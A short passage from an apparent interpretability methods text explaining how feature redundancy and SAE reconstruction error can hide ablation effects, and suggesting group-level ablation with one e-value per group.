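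Redundancy may explain why some of the features in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had an effect when added but not when removed. The SAE's reconstruction error can also prevent a removal from having an effect. Guo and colleagues left this error in place during ablation, so any information it contained about the feature could still reach later layers.

Ablating groups of features can reveal these effects. There are too many pairs to test, but a researcher could group near-copies as described earlier and calculate one e-value per group. A discovery would then mean that the group affects the behaviour, but not that every feature in it does.
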